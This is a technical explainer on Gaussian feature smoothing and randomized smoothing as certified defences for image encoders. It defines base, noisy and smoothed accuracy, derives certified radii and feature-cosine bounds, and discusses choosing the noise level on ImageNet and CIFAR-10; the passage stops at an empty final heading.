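# Clean accuracy under Gaussian feature smoothing, and its repair by learned correction

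## Smoothed features and the three kinds of clean accuracy

Gaussian feature smoothing protects a neural network against small, malicious changes to its input. The method runs the network's encoder, the part that turns an input such as a photograph into a vector of numbers, on many copies of the input, each with fresh random noise, and averages the results. The average can change only slowly as the photograph changes, which puts a provable limit on what an attacker can achieve. But the average usually differs from what the encoder produces for the clean photograph, so the network may make more mistakes on inputs that nobody has tampered with. Much recent work tries to recover the lost accuracy while keeping the provable limit.

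*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes how an adversary can usually alter a correctly classified image so slightly that it looks the same to a human, yet the network assigns it to a wrong class. Researchers call such changes adversarial perturbations. Stronger attacks later broke many of the defences that were supported only by experiments. A certified defence comes with a proof that no perturbation below a stated size changes the output.

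The usual measure of a perturbation's size is its ℓ2 norm, or Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the input values. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, a perturbation of norm 1 could change a single pixel over its whole range of 255 levels, or a thousand pixels by about 8 levels each.

An encoder maps an input to a vector, called the input's feature. CLIP, a widely used encoder, gives an image and its matching caption features that point in similar directions. Features are often scaled to length one so that only direction matters. The cosine similarity of two such vectors is their inner product, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite. A simple classifier can store one reference vector per class, called a prototype, and choose the class whose prototype has the highest cosine similarity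 with the feature. Successful attacks typically change the classifier's answer by distorting the feature, so Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026) try to stabilise the feature itself in *Feature-Space Smoothing*.

All the guarantees use the function Φ(z), the probability that a draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. For example, Φ(0) = 0.5 and Φ(1) ≈ 0.84. Its inverse Φ⁻¹ turns a probability back into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28.

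### Smoothing a classifier

Feature smoothing descends from randomised smoothing, which builds a new classifier g out of an ordinary classifier f. To classify an image x, the procedure makes many copies of x, adds independent Gaussian noise to every value in every copy, runs f on each copy and returns the class that f chose most often. In symbols,

g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + ε) = c) is largest, with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I),

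where σ, the noise level, is the standard deviation of the noise added to each input value. Let p_A be the probability that f assigns a noisy copy to the winning class and p_B the probability for the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that g gives the same answer for every input closer to x, in ℓ2 norm, than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

This R is the certified radius. With σ = 0.5 and a vote of 90% against 10%, R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. A vote of 60% against 40% gives 0.13.

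The proof compares the distribution of noisy copies of x with that of noisy copies of the attacked input x + δ. If δ is short relative to σ, the two distributions overlap heavily, so f cannot behave very differently on them. Cohen and colleagues showed that if f returns class A on a share p of the first distribution, it returns A on a share of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ) of the second. The classifier that attains this minimum has a flat decision boundary at right angles to δ. With two classes, A is guaranteed to keep its majority as long as the minimum exceeds one half, which is equivalent to ‖δ‖ being below σΦ⁻¹(p). No larger radius can be proved from the two class probabilities alone. The argument does not depend on the inner workings of f, and *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) restates the same bounds as valid for any architecture and any input.

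The noise is much larger than the perturbations it guards against. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so noise at σ = 0.5 has a typical ℓ2 length of about 194, while the certified radii are of the order of 1. Ordinary classifiers are not trained on images this noisy, and *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) notes that a smoothed classifier tends to perform poorly when its base classifier is not robust to Gaussian noise. In the formula, R grows with both σ and p_A, but p_A tends to fall as σ increases. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, explains that too little noise gives a weak certificate and too much destroys the information about the class.

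Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to find a lower confidence limit for p_A. They then set p_B to one minus that limit, which simplifies the radius to σΦ⁻¹(p_A). If the limit does not exceed one half, the procedure abstains. Because the limit comes from sampling, the certificate holds only with high probability (99.9% in their experiments). Certification is also slow, taking 110 seconds for one image from ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Prediction without a certificate needs far fewer copies and took 0.15 seconds with 100.

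### Smoothing an encoder

A vote is of no use with an encoder, because two noisy copies almost never yield exactly the same feature. The natural substitute is the mean. For an encoder f with features of length one, the smoothed encoder is

f̂(x) = E[f(x + ε)], with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I).

Despite its name, feature smoothing adds noise to the input, not directly to the feature vector. It runs the encoder on each noisy copy and averages the resulting features. The method guarantees a feature cosine bound, which is a proven lower limit on the cosine similarity between the smoothed feature of an attacked input and the original encoder's feature of the clean input.

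Averaging noisy features and voting on their classes can give different results. Suppose the prototypes for "cat" and "dog" lie at 0° and 90°, with the boundary at 45°, and a clean photograph of a cat has its feature at 30°. Three of five noisy copies have features at 40° and two at 80°. A vote returns "cat", three to two. The average of the five vectors points to about 56°, on the dog side, because the two features far from the boundary outweigh the three close to it. Its cosine similarity with the clean feature (the clean fidelity) is still 0.90, so a smoothed feature can stay fairly close to the original and still be in the wrong class. The average is also shorter than the original vectors, with a length of 0.94 instead of 1.

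An older design does put noise inside the network. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, proposed PixelDP, which inserts a noise layer either at the image or after one of the hidden layers. They borrowed the mathematics from differential privacy, a theory of randomising computations on a database so that a change to one record cannot shift the distribution of outputs by much; in PixelDP, pixels take the place of records. The guarantee then depends on the sensitivity of the layers before the noise, which is the largest possible ratio between a change in their output and the change in the input that caused it:

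Δ = max ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, where h stands for those layers.

If these layers can amplify a change a hundredfold, a perturbation of norm 0.1 may reach the noise layer with norm 10. Noise that would have masked the original perturbation may then be too small, so the noise has to grow in proportion to Δ.

Δ is exactly 1 for noise added to the pixels. For noise added after a single linear layer, it equals the largest singular value of the weight matrix under ℓ2 attacks. Deeper in the network, Δ can only be bounded by multiplying the bounds of successive layers, and the product gets looser with each layer. Batch normalisation, which is common in image networks, does not seem to fit this calculation. Unconstrained training also scales up the early layers and voids the guarantee, so Lecuyer and colleagues renormalised those layers during training. They generally advised adding the noise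 early. The makers of large pretrained encoders normally imposed no such constraint, so noise on the input is the obvious choice for these models because it requires no knowledge of the encoder's sensitivity.

### From noise layers to Feature-Space Smoothing

PixelDP, posted in 2018 and published in 2019, was presented as the first certified defence to work at the scale of ImageNet. It certified 60% of predictions as correct against perturbations up to norm 0.1, but it reduced accuracy on clean inputs by 8.5 percentage points, so the method has had this drawback from the start. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues proved the tight radius given above without relying on differential privacy. Both groups trained their networks on noisy data, which takes a lot of compute for a large model and is impossible for anyone who cannot retrain it. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) removed this requirement by placing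 a separately trained denoiser in front of an existing classifier.

Later work certified outputs other than class labels. Kumar and Goldstein (2021), in *Center Smoothing*, covered outputs such as images and sets, which can be compared by distance but not chosen by vote. They returned the centre of a small ball containing at least half of the noisy outputs rather than the mean, because a few outliers can move a mean a long way. They also credited earlier work with showing that the mean of bounded vectors changes at a bounded rate. Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues (2022), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning*, took the mean of features of length one and certified the choice of the nearest class prototype, in a setting where the model sees only a few examples of each new class.

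*Feature-Space Smoothing*, first posted by Xia and colleagues in January 2026, uses mathematically the same smoothed encoder as Pautov and colleagues. Its guarantee takes a different form, cosine similarity to the original clean feature, which any later component that works by cosine similarity can use. Xia and colleagues also add two trained parts, a denoiser before the encoder and a smoothness mapper after it, and test the combination on language models that accept images.

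### Base, noisy and smoothed accuracy

For an ordinary model, clean accuracy is the share of untampered test inputs that it answers correctly. When noise is involved, the term can refer to three numbers. Base accuracy is the original model's accuracy without noise. Noisy accuracy is the model's accuracy when it sees a single noisy copy of each input. Smoothed accuracy is the accuracy of the noise-averaged model, which uses many noisy copies of each clean input to produce one answer.

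An invented test set of ten photographs, with only two possible classes, shows how far they can diverge:

| Photographs | Original model, no noise | Noisy copies classified correctly | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | right | 80% | right |
| 1 | right | 60% | right |
| 2 | right | 30% | wrong |
| 1 | wrong | 10% | wrong |

Base accuracy is 90%, since the original model gets nine of the ten photographs right. Noisy accuracy is the average of the third column, or 61%. Smoothed accuracy is 70%, because the vote is right for seven photographs. The vote corrects the scattered errors on copies of the first seven photographs, but it gets the next two wrong because errors on their copies are frequent. Voting can also lower accuracy overall. If the model classified 45% of the copies of every photograph correctly, noisy accuracy would be 45% and smoothed accuracy would be zero. With a smoothed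 encoder, the classifier's decision on the average feature replaces the vote, and the three definitions stay the same.

Published labels do not reliably distinguish these accuracies. Cohen and colleagues list a "standard accuracy" of 57% for ImageNet at σ = 0.5, which is a smoothed accuracy. Xia and colleagues list a "clean" accuracy of 92.4% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, a language model with an image encoder, on an image classification task, and 80.4% under Gaussian noise. For the unprotected model, the first is a base accuracy and the second is a noisy accuracy.

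Smoothed accuracy also depends on the number of noisy copies, because a procedure that abstains on close votes does so more often with fewer copies. At σ = 0.25, the prediction procedure of Cohen and colleagues abstained on 12% of ImageNet images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000.

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the smoothed model answers correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size. The ImageNet model with a smoothed accuracy of 57% had a certified accuracy of 37% at radius 1 and 19% at radius 2. At radius zero, certified and smoothed accuracy are the same in principle, as Lecuyer and colleagues note for their own definition. In practice, certified accuracy at radius zero is a lower bound on smoothed accuracy, because a certification procedure may fail to certify a correct answer.

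Only smoothed accuracy describes the model that has the guarantee. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) explains that averaging turns the original model into a smoothed classifier, and that the certificate applies to this smoothed classifier. Computing a certified radius does not make the original model any harder to fool. A prediction from a single noisy copy has no guarantee either, because it is random and the proof concerns probabilities and averages over the noise. Reporting base accuracy beside a certified radius therefore combines the strengths of two different models, and no user can get both on the same input.

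The difference can be large. In an ImageNet test restricted to 50 classes, Xia and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 95.9% for CLIP with both added parts at σ = 0.5, and a certified accuracy of 86.7% at radius zero. The higher figure appears to have been measured on inputs without noise, since the corresponding figure in their image–text retrieval tests is the same at every noise level. For a user who wants the guarantee, the relevant figure is 86.7%, the proven minimum.

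A system that uses the original model for ordinary inputs and the smoothed one only under attack has to tell the two situations apart, and an attacker can target that decision too. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (Kumari, Bhardwaj and Jindal, 2023) describes ACES, which chooses between the two models for each input. Making that choice robust requires smoothing the selector as well.

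## Why noise distorts features, and how much of the loss is recoverable

The average of an encoder's noisy features can differ from its clean feature for several reasons. The encoder may handle noisy images badly, which a denoiser or further training can improve. Averaging also makes the features less sensitive to changes in the input, and the guarantee requires some of that loss of sensitivity.

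### Images unlike the training data

At σ = 0.25, the noise on a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has a typical norm of about 97. *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses* (Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2020) lists standard deviations of about 0.23 for the red, green and blue values in ImageNet. This implies that a typical image differs from a plain rectangle in the average ImageNet colour by a vector of norm about 88, which is slightly smaller than the noise.

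*Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing* (Pal and Sulam, 2023) describes smoothing an unmodified classifier as an out-of-distribution problem, meaning that the model receives inputs unlike its training data. The certification method itself causes this mismatch. Gao and colleagues compared classifiers trained with and without noise and found that those trained without it dropped severely in accuracy at lower noise levels.

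Training an encoder to resist small adversarial perturbations does not make it robust to noise of this size. Xia and colleagues tested LLaVA with two encoders trained this way, FARE and TeCoA. Gaussian noise reduced classification accuracy from 93.4% to 72.8% with FARE and from 88.2% to 59.2% with TeCoA, but by only 12 points with the ordinary encoder.

Much of this loss should be recoverable, because the noise leaves most of the picture's content intact. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar values, but the noise on them is independent, so averaging blocks of 4 × 4 pixels cuts noise of 0.25 to about 0.06 and still leaves a 56 × 56 image. Cohen and colleagues similarly point out that higher-resolution images tolerate more noise before they lose the content that distinguishes the classes. A trained denoiser can use far subtler regularities than the similarity of neighbouring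 pixels.

### What averaging removes

Whatever the encoder has learned, averaging convolves it with the Gaussian density. This acts as a low-pass filter, which keeps slow variations and weakens rapid ones. These are variations in the feature as the input changes, not fine details in the picture.

Suppose that one coordinate of the feature varies as cos(ωx) along some direction in input space, where x is the position along that direction and ω sets how rapidly the coordinate oscillates. For a noisy copy,

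cos(ω(x + ε)) = cos(ωx) cos(ωε) − sin(ωx) sin(ωε).

The noise is symmetric around zero, so sin(ωε) averages to zero. The average of cos(ωε) is exp(−ω²σ²/2), and therefore

E[cos(ω(x + ε))] = exp(−ω²σ²/2) · cos(ωx).

The oscillation keeps its shape but shrinks to 99.5% of its height at ωσ = 0.1, 61% at ωσ = 1, and 14% at ωσ = 2. Smoothing leaves a straight-line response unchanged because deviations above and below cancel. This agrees with Cohen and colleagues, who show that a two-class linear classifier and its smoothed version are identical.

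The same factor provides the robustness. The steepest slope of cos(ωx) is ω, and after smoothing it is ω · exp(−ω²σ²/2), which never exceeds 0.61/σ however large ω is. With σ = 0.5 and ω = 4, the slope falls from 4 to 0.54, so a small change in the input moves the coordinate about a seventh as far as it did before smoothing.

A correction placed after the average could divide each oscillation by its shrinkage factor. Given the exact average, it would recover the original function, including the slope of 4, so an attacker could change the output as much as before smoothing. The division would also magnify sampling errors, by a factor of 7.4 at ωσ = 2 and 90 at ωσ = 3. Even a later component that only partly inverts the filter amplifies the effect of an attack wherever it amplifies differences between averaged features.

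### Correcting each noisy copy before the average

Xia and colleagues avoid this problem by applying their denoiser and smoothness mapper to every noisy copy and then averaging the results. The output is still a Gaussian average of a bounded quantity, so its rate of change has the same kind of limit. The correction can still reduce the distortion because it can use information about what real inputs look like.

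A toy case shows how correction can recover the loss. The input is a single number, the feature is cos(4x), the noise has standard deviation σ = 0.5, and the only real inputs are 0 and 3. At x = 0, plain averaging returns 0.14 instead of the clean value 1. Replacing each noisy value with the nearer of 0 and 3 before computing the cosine brings the average within 0.003 of the clean value, because noise carries 0 past the midpoint of 1.5 with a probability of only 0.13%. An attacker who shifts the input from 0 to 0.5 raises the probability of a wrong replacement to 2.3%, but the average still hardly changes.

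This works because the two real inputs are six standard deviations apart. If they were 0 and 0.5 instead, noise would push 31% of each input's copies past the midpoint. A more sophisticated correction could not do better on both inputs, because many noisy values are almost as likely to have come from one as from the other.

### A ceiling on every correction

The same ambiguity limits the Gaussian robustness score Ŝ for any encoder and any correction applied before averaging. Ŝ is the mean cosine similarity between the features of noisy inputs and the clean feature, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A higher Ŝ gives a higher feature cosine bound.

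Take two inputs x₁ and x₂ at distance r, with opposite clean features z and −z. Let f(u) be the feature that the whole system, including any correction, produces for a noisy image u, and define

h(u) = (1 + f(u) · z) / 2,

which lies between 0 and 1 for features of length one. Write ĥ(x) for the average of h over noisy copies of x. The score of x₁ is ĥ(x₁). The score of x₂ is 1 − ĥ(x₂), because its clean feature points the other way.

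Cohen and colleagues cite a general result for such averages: if a function takes values between 0 and 1, then Φ⁻¹ of its Gaussian average changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. Hence

Φ⁻¹(ĥ(x₁)) − Φ⁻¹(ĥ(x₂)) ≤ r/σ.

Since Φ⁻¹(1 − p) = −Φ⁻¹(p), this is the same as

Φ⁻¹(Ŝ(x₁)) + Φ⁻¹(Ŝ(x₂)) ≤ r/σ.

If the two scores are equal, neither can exceed Φ(r/(2σ)). For r = 1, this limit is 0.84 at σ = 0.5 and 0.69 at σ = 1. Choosing the nearer input reaches the limit exactly. One input can score above the limit only if the other scores below it. With r = 1 and σ = 0.5, if x₁ scores 0.98, x₂ can score at most 0.48, and a score below 0.5 means that the average feature points away from the clean one.

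A ceiling on the score does not necessarily limit accuracy. If two inputs with opposite features both score 0.84 under the nearer-input rule, the average feature of each is 0.68 times its clean feature. Only the length has changed, so a cosine classifier still answers correctly. The ceiling does limit the guarantee. By the same general result, Φ⁻¹(ĥ) can fall by up to 1/σ for each unit of distance that an attacker moves the input. From a score of Φ(r/(2σ)), an attack of norm r/2 could therefore bring ĥ down to 0.5, where the feature cosine bound is zero. This point lies exactly halfway to the other input. Higher scores are possible when the features are not fully opposite. If they are at right angles, the nearer-input rule already achieves a score of 0.92 for r = 1 and σ = 0.5.

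For photographs, a distance of 1 is tiny, equivalent to changing each of one pixel's three colour values by 0.58. Two images that differ by 0.5 in every colour value of a 10 × 10 patch are 8.7 apart, and at σ = 0.5 their ceiling is practically 1. The limit matters mainly when the answer depends on a few pixels, such as a decimal point in a small scanned number. For broad classes of objects, it allows nearly all of the loss to be repaired in principle. However, the calculation covers only two candidate images, and a real denoiser has to find the right one among all plausible images, so it may fall well short of the ceiling.

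### Shorter features

As in the two-input case, an average of unit vectors has length less than 1 unless all the vectors are the same. The squared length of the average feature over the noise equals the mean cosine similarity between the features of two independent noisy copies of the input, so a mean similarity of 0.5 gives a length of about 0.71.

A change in the averaged feature's length doesn't affect a classifier based on cosine similarity, which divides by that length. It may affect a language model that processes the features through its own trained layers, because those layers were trained on features of normal length. Rescaling the average to length one is simple, but it also magnifies every difference, so a feature of length 0.2 becomes five times as sensitive to sampling error and to attack.

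Length also complicates the reading of the score, since

2Ŝ − 1 = (length of the smoothed feature) × (clean fidelity).

A score of 0.84 could come from a feature of length 0.68 that points in exactly the original direction, or from one of length 0.9 with a clean fidelity of about 0.76, which puts it 41° from the original. A correction that raises the score may therefore have improved the direction, or it may only have made the noisy features more similar to one another.

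In practice the system averages a limited number of noisy copies, which leaves a random sampling error in the direction too. Averaging more copies reduces this error but takes more computation. When Xia and colleagues attacked LLaVA's encoder, the cosine similarity between attacked and clean features was 0.450 with one noisy copy, 0.590 with eight and 0.609 with 64. Eight copies therefore removed most of the sampling error, and the remaining gap from 1 had other causes.

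### Decision regions that shrink

The low-pass filter changes a classifier's decision regions, the sets of inputs assigned to each class. In *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020) proved that a bounded region, one that fits inside some ball, shrinks when σ is large enough and eventually vanishes. In a problem with c classes, a region that fits inside a ball of radius R in d dimensions has vanished once σ exceeds R√(c/d).

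The dimension d matters because Gaussian noise has a typical length of σ√d. When this is well above R, almost every noisy copy lands outside the ball, even if the clean input is at the centre. For two classes and R = 1, Mohapatra and colleagues calculated that the region disappears at σ = 0.651 in three dimensions and at σ = 0.141 in fifty. Unbounded regions can also shrink. For example, the tip of a narrow cone moves inward by a distance proportional to σ, because most noisy copies of a point near the tip fall outside the cone.

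In real classifiers, smoothing reduces accuracy much more for some classes than for others. Mohapatra and colleagues smoothed an ImageNet classifier trained without noise and measured its accuracy on each class. The median class accuracy fell from 78% without noise to 10% at σ = 0.25 and zero at σ = 0.5, where the best class still had 56%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, more than three quarters of the classes had zero accuracy at σ = 0.5, while one had 98%, probably because the network assigned nearly every very noisy image to that class. These results combine the geometric effect with the effect of training without noise, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

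Training on noisy images removes much of the imbalance. At σ = 0.12 on CIFAR-10, the worst and best class accuracies were 0% and 100% without noise training, and 67% and 94% with it. But the gap widened again as the noise increased. At σ = 1, the noise-trained model recognised 68% of ships and only 22% of cats. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) describes a proposed explanation, which is that cats lie more often in bounded, convex regions, which shrink, and ships in regions that curve the other way and expand. It calls the disparity a serious fairness issue. Average accuracy can hide this disparity, since it may fall only modestly even when the model fails on nearly all images of one class.

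Mohapatra and colleagues also tried increasing the number of noisy copies of each training image, but this did not reliably help. With 25 copies instead of one, accuracy on the worst class rose from 67% to 78% at σ = 0.12, but only from 22% to 27% at σ = 1. With 50 copies, accuracy on the worst class fell to zero at σ = 0.5.

The theorems are about majority votes, so they do not apply exactly to a smoothed encoder, which averages features. But the averaging is the same convolution, and a class that occupies a compact region of input space is likewise vulnerable because most noisy copies of its inputs lie outside that region.

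### When training on noise need not cost accuracy

Gao and colleagues asked at what noise level training on noisy data starts to rule out correct answers. In their model, every training image spreads its label over the surrounding input space, with a weight given by the noise density. Each point then takes the label with the largest total weight. A training image is certain to keep its own label if its own weight there exceeds the combined weight of all the others. For Gaussian noise the condition is

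Σ exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²) < 1,

where the sum runs over all other training images x′. An image with eight neighbours at distance 1, for example, satisfies it as long as σ is below 1/√(2 ln 8) ≈ 0.49.

According to the theorem, every training set has a threshold noise level below which every possible labelling of the training images remains achievable, so noise need not hurt accuracy on them. Above the threshold, some labellings become impossible, starting with those in which one image has a different label from all its neighbours. Accuracy then suffers only if the true labelling is among those lost. Having fewer possible labellings can make learning easier, and Gao and colleagues observed that the gap between training and test accuracy narrowed as noise increased, although both accuracies fell.

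To test the idea without natural similarities within classes, they assigned random labels to MNIST's handwritten digits and repeated the experiment 30 times. A network trained without noise learned all the random labels. Training accuracy fell steadily as the noise increased, while test accuracy stayed near the 10% expected from guessing. Noise evidently makes it harder to give different labels to nearby images.

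The threshold is a less certain explanation for the losses on large photographs. By the pixel statistics above, two unrelated ImageNet images of 224 × 224 pixels are about 124 apart. If all 1.2 million training images were that far from one another, the condition would hold up to σ ≈ 23. Even at a tenth of that distance, it would hold up to about 2.3, and typical smoothing uses σ of 1 or less. Dense clusters of near-duplicates could lower the threshold. Otherwise, the difficulty of learning to recognise noisy images seems a more likely cause than a shortage of achievable labellings. The theorem also covers only the training images and the training procedure, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it gives no assurance about the later smoothing step.

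Pal and Sulam show that noise training can increase the error. They analyse two-class problems and assume that the learner finds the best possible classifier for its training distribution, so their analysis largely ignores the difficulty of learning from noisy images. If the separate regions of one class lie far apart, noise training shrinks each region and smoothing then shrinks it again, so a classifier trained on clean data does better. If the regions are close enough to influence one another, noise training can reduce the error. Experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 suggested that real images belong to this second case. Pal and Sulam also obtained better results when the noise level in training differed from the one used for smoothing, although practitioners usually set them equal.

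### When a shifted feature changes the answer

A distorted feature is still classified correctly if it stays on the right side of the decision boundary. Xia and colleagues derive how far a feature can move before the answer might change. Let z be the clean feature, t_y the reference vector of the correct answer and t_k that of a competing answer, all of length one. The feature's cosine similarities to the two references are a_y = z · t_y and a_k = z · t_k, and their difference, a_y − a_k, is the margin. The similarity between the references is ρ = t_y · t_k.

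A feature v is on the boundary if it is equally similar to both references, which means v · (t_y − t_k) = 0. The boundary is therefore a flat surface through the origin, at right angles to the vector t_y − t_k. That vector has squared length 2(1 − ρ), so the distance of z from the surface is (a_y − a_k)/√(2(1 − ρ)). Projecting z onto the surface gives the direction of the nearest boundary feature. By Pythagoras, the length of the projection, which is also its cosine similarity with z, is

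γ = √(1 − (a_y − a_k)² / (2(1 − ρ))).

As long as the smoothed feature has a cosine similarity above γ with the clean feature, the correct answer still scores higher than this competitor. With several competitors, the similarity must exceed the largest γ. In the earlier example of a cat at 30° between prototypes at 0° and 90°, the margin is 0.366, ρ is 0 and γ is 0.966. The smoothed feature's clean fidelity was 0.90, which is below γ, so the classifier could switch to "dog".

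Small margins make the requirement severe. Suppose that two captions have a similarity of ρ = 0.7 and the correct one leads by 0.05. Then

γ = √(1 − 0.0025/0.6) ≈ 0.998,

which allows a rotation of less than 4°. A smoothed feature with a cosine similarity of 0.99 has turned by 8°, and its answer is no longer certain. Compare a classifier with well-separated prototypes, where ρ = 0.1 and the margin is 0.6. Its γ is 0.894, so it tolerates a rotation of up to 27°.

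Falling below γ makes a wrong answer possible but not inevitable, because only movement towards the competitor can change the answer. Rotating a feature of 768 numbers by 8° in a random direction typically moves it only 0.005 towards or away from the boundary. The feature in the example is 0.065 from the boundary between the two captions, so random drift would rarely change the answer. However, the shift caused by noise is probably not random, because averaging the noisy copies cancels their scattered differences and keeps whatever they have in common. For instance, if noise makes the encoder represent many images as grainy, the shift may systematically favour captions that mention texture.

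Xia and colleagues found wide margins with their 50-class ImageNet classifier and much tighter ones on COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, where many captions overlapped in meaning. With CLIP and both added parts at σ = 0.5, accuracy on COCO fell from 56.1% without noise to a certified 26.8% at radius zero, compared with a drop of about nine points on ImageNet. Part of the drop on COCO may come from the proof, which has to assume that the feature moves straight towards the closest competitor.

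## Choosing the noise level and measuring what it costs

More noise can give a stronger guarantee but usually lowers accuracy, so anyone choosing σ has to measure both effects on their model. It is best to do this before training a denoiser or other correction, because the uncorrected results show how much accuracy there is to recover.

The choice of noise level starts from the attack size b, the largest ℓ2 norm that the guarantee must cover. Attack limits often take another form, such as a cap on the change to each image value. The attacks that Xia and colleagues ran on LLaVA could change each value by up to 16 of its 255 levels. On a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, such an attack can reach an ℓ2 norm of about 24, far beyond certified radii of the order of 1. A system may withstand the attack in tests, but the certificate does not cover it.

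The attack size must also be measured at the resolution at which the system adds the noise. Cohen and colleagues show how to turn a smoothed classifier for small images into one for images of twice the width and height, by averaging each 2 × 2 block of pixels and then applying the old classifier. Averaging halves the noise, so the new classifier can use twice the σ and give the same answers, with twice the certified radius. A radius of 1 at 56 × 56 pixels therefore corresponds to a radius of 4 at 224 × 224.

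Published work mostly uses values of σ between 0.12 and 1. For a classifier, the attack size and the number of noisy copies set a minimum σ. Even if the classifier assigns all n noisy copies of an image to the same class, sampling shows only that the class probability p_A is at least α^(1/n), where α is the accepted chance of error. With α = 0.001, this limits the certified radius to 1.5σ for 100 copies, 2.5σ for 1,000, 3.2σ for 10,000 and 3.8σ for 100,000. Certifying a radius of 1 with 100,000 copies therefore requires a σ of at least 0.26.

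### How many noisy copies each measurement needs

All five figures below should come from the same held-out images for every candidate σ. The final result should come from a separate set of images, because on the images used to select it, the best of several candidates tends to look better than it is.

| Measurement | Noisy copies per image | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Base accuracy | none | The original model sees the clean image once |
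| Noisy accuracy | 1 | Random errors average out over the test images |
| Smoothed accuracy | the number planned for actual use | Fewer copies mean more sampling error and more abstentions |
| Gaussian robustness score Ŝ | about 10,000 | Small errors in the score change the radius |
| Certified accuracy | 10,000 to 100,000 | The proof needs a confidence limit, often on a probability close to 1 |

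The number of test images limits how precisely noisy accuracy can be measured. With 500 images and an accuracy near 80%, the standard error is about 1.8 percentage points. Testing more noisy copies of the same images removes only part of this error.

A majority vote over 100 noisy copies of each input gives a usable estimate of smoothed accuracy. Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure abstains unless the top class's lead over the runner-up would be very unlikely if the two were equally probable. When the votes split between two classes and α = 0.001, the winner needs at least 67 of 100 votes, but just under 52% of 10,000. On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, accuracy was 65% with 100 copies, 68% with 1,000 and 69% with 10,000. With 100 copies, most abstentions were on images that the smoothed classifier would have misclassified.

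For a smoothed encoder, the sampling error in the feature's direction depends on how much the noisy features differ. If the features of two noisy copies have a mean cosine similarity of m, the average of n copies typically lies at an angle θ from the exact average, where

tan²θ ≈ (1 − m)/(nm).

For m = 0.5, the angle is 19° with eight copies, 5.7° with 100 and 0.6° with 10,000. The smoothed accuracy measured with 10,000 copies would therefore not be the accuracy of a system that uses eight. Xia and colleagues used eight copies when running LLaVA, which took 0.89 seconds per image, compared with 0.53 seconds for one copy and 4.04 seconds for 64.

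Xia and colleagues drew 10,000 copies per image to estimate the score Ŝ. A guarantee strictly needs a lower confidence limit on Ŝ, not just the sample average. Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to any quantity between 0 and 1, puts this limit 0.019 below the average for 10,000 copies at 99.9% confidence. At σ = 0.5 and a score of 0.81, this shortens the radius within which the feature cosine bound stays above 0.5 by about 0.03. With 100 copies, the limit would be 0.19 below the average, which is enough to reduce that radius to zero. Limits that use the measured spread of the similarities can be much tighter. Xia and colleagues mention a lower confidence limit for ordinary randomised smoothing but appear to calculate their own radii from the estimated score, so those radii may be slightly too large.

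Certified accuracy needs the most noisy copies per input because the number of copies limits the radius that can be certified. Cohen and colleagues corrected their overall ImageNet accuracy for the small chance of wrong certificates, and the difference was negligible. Their sample of only 500 images matters more, because it gives a certified accuracy of 49% a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points.

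### The cost on ImageNet

Cohen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on noisy images at three noise levels. They used no denoiser or feature correction. The table gives certified accuracy by radius, and the column for radius 0 shows the smoothed accuracy.

| σ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% | 0% |
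| 1.0 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 12% |

A ResNet-50 trained without noise usually classifies about 76% of ImageNet images correctly, so smoothing lowered accuracy by roughly 9, 19 and 32 points. But the smoothed models were much more robust than an undefended network of the same design, which Cohen and colleagues attacked for comparison.

The 19% at radius 2 comes from the model with σ = 1, whose smoothed accuracy is 44%. A summary table in the paper lists it under σ = 0.5, with a smoothed accuracy of 57%, but the detailed results contradict this, and a model at σ = 0.5 cannot certify a radius above 1.9 with 100,000 copies.

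For an attack size of 0.5, σ = 0.25 is the best of the three on both measures. For an attack size of 1, σ = 0.5 certifies the most images, but raising σ from 0.25 to 0.5 lowers smoothed accuracy by 10 points.

Choosing the noise level by certified accuracy alone can sacrifice a lot of smoothed accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, certified accuracy was 42% with σ = 0.25 and 43% with σ = 0.5, but smoothed accuracy fell from 77% to 66%. At radius 1, certified accuracy was 22% with both σ = 0.5 and σ = 1, but smoothed accuracy fell from 66% to 47%. A sensible rule is to set a minimum certified accuracy at the chosen attack size, then take the noise level with the highest smoothed accuracy among those that reach it.

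Many papers report the best certified accuracy at each radius over all values of σ. Such a curve combines several models, but a user has to choose one before seeing any inputs. No single model in the table has both 67% certified accuracy at radius 0 and 12% at radius 3.

### When more noise shrinks the radius

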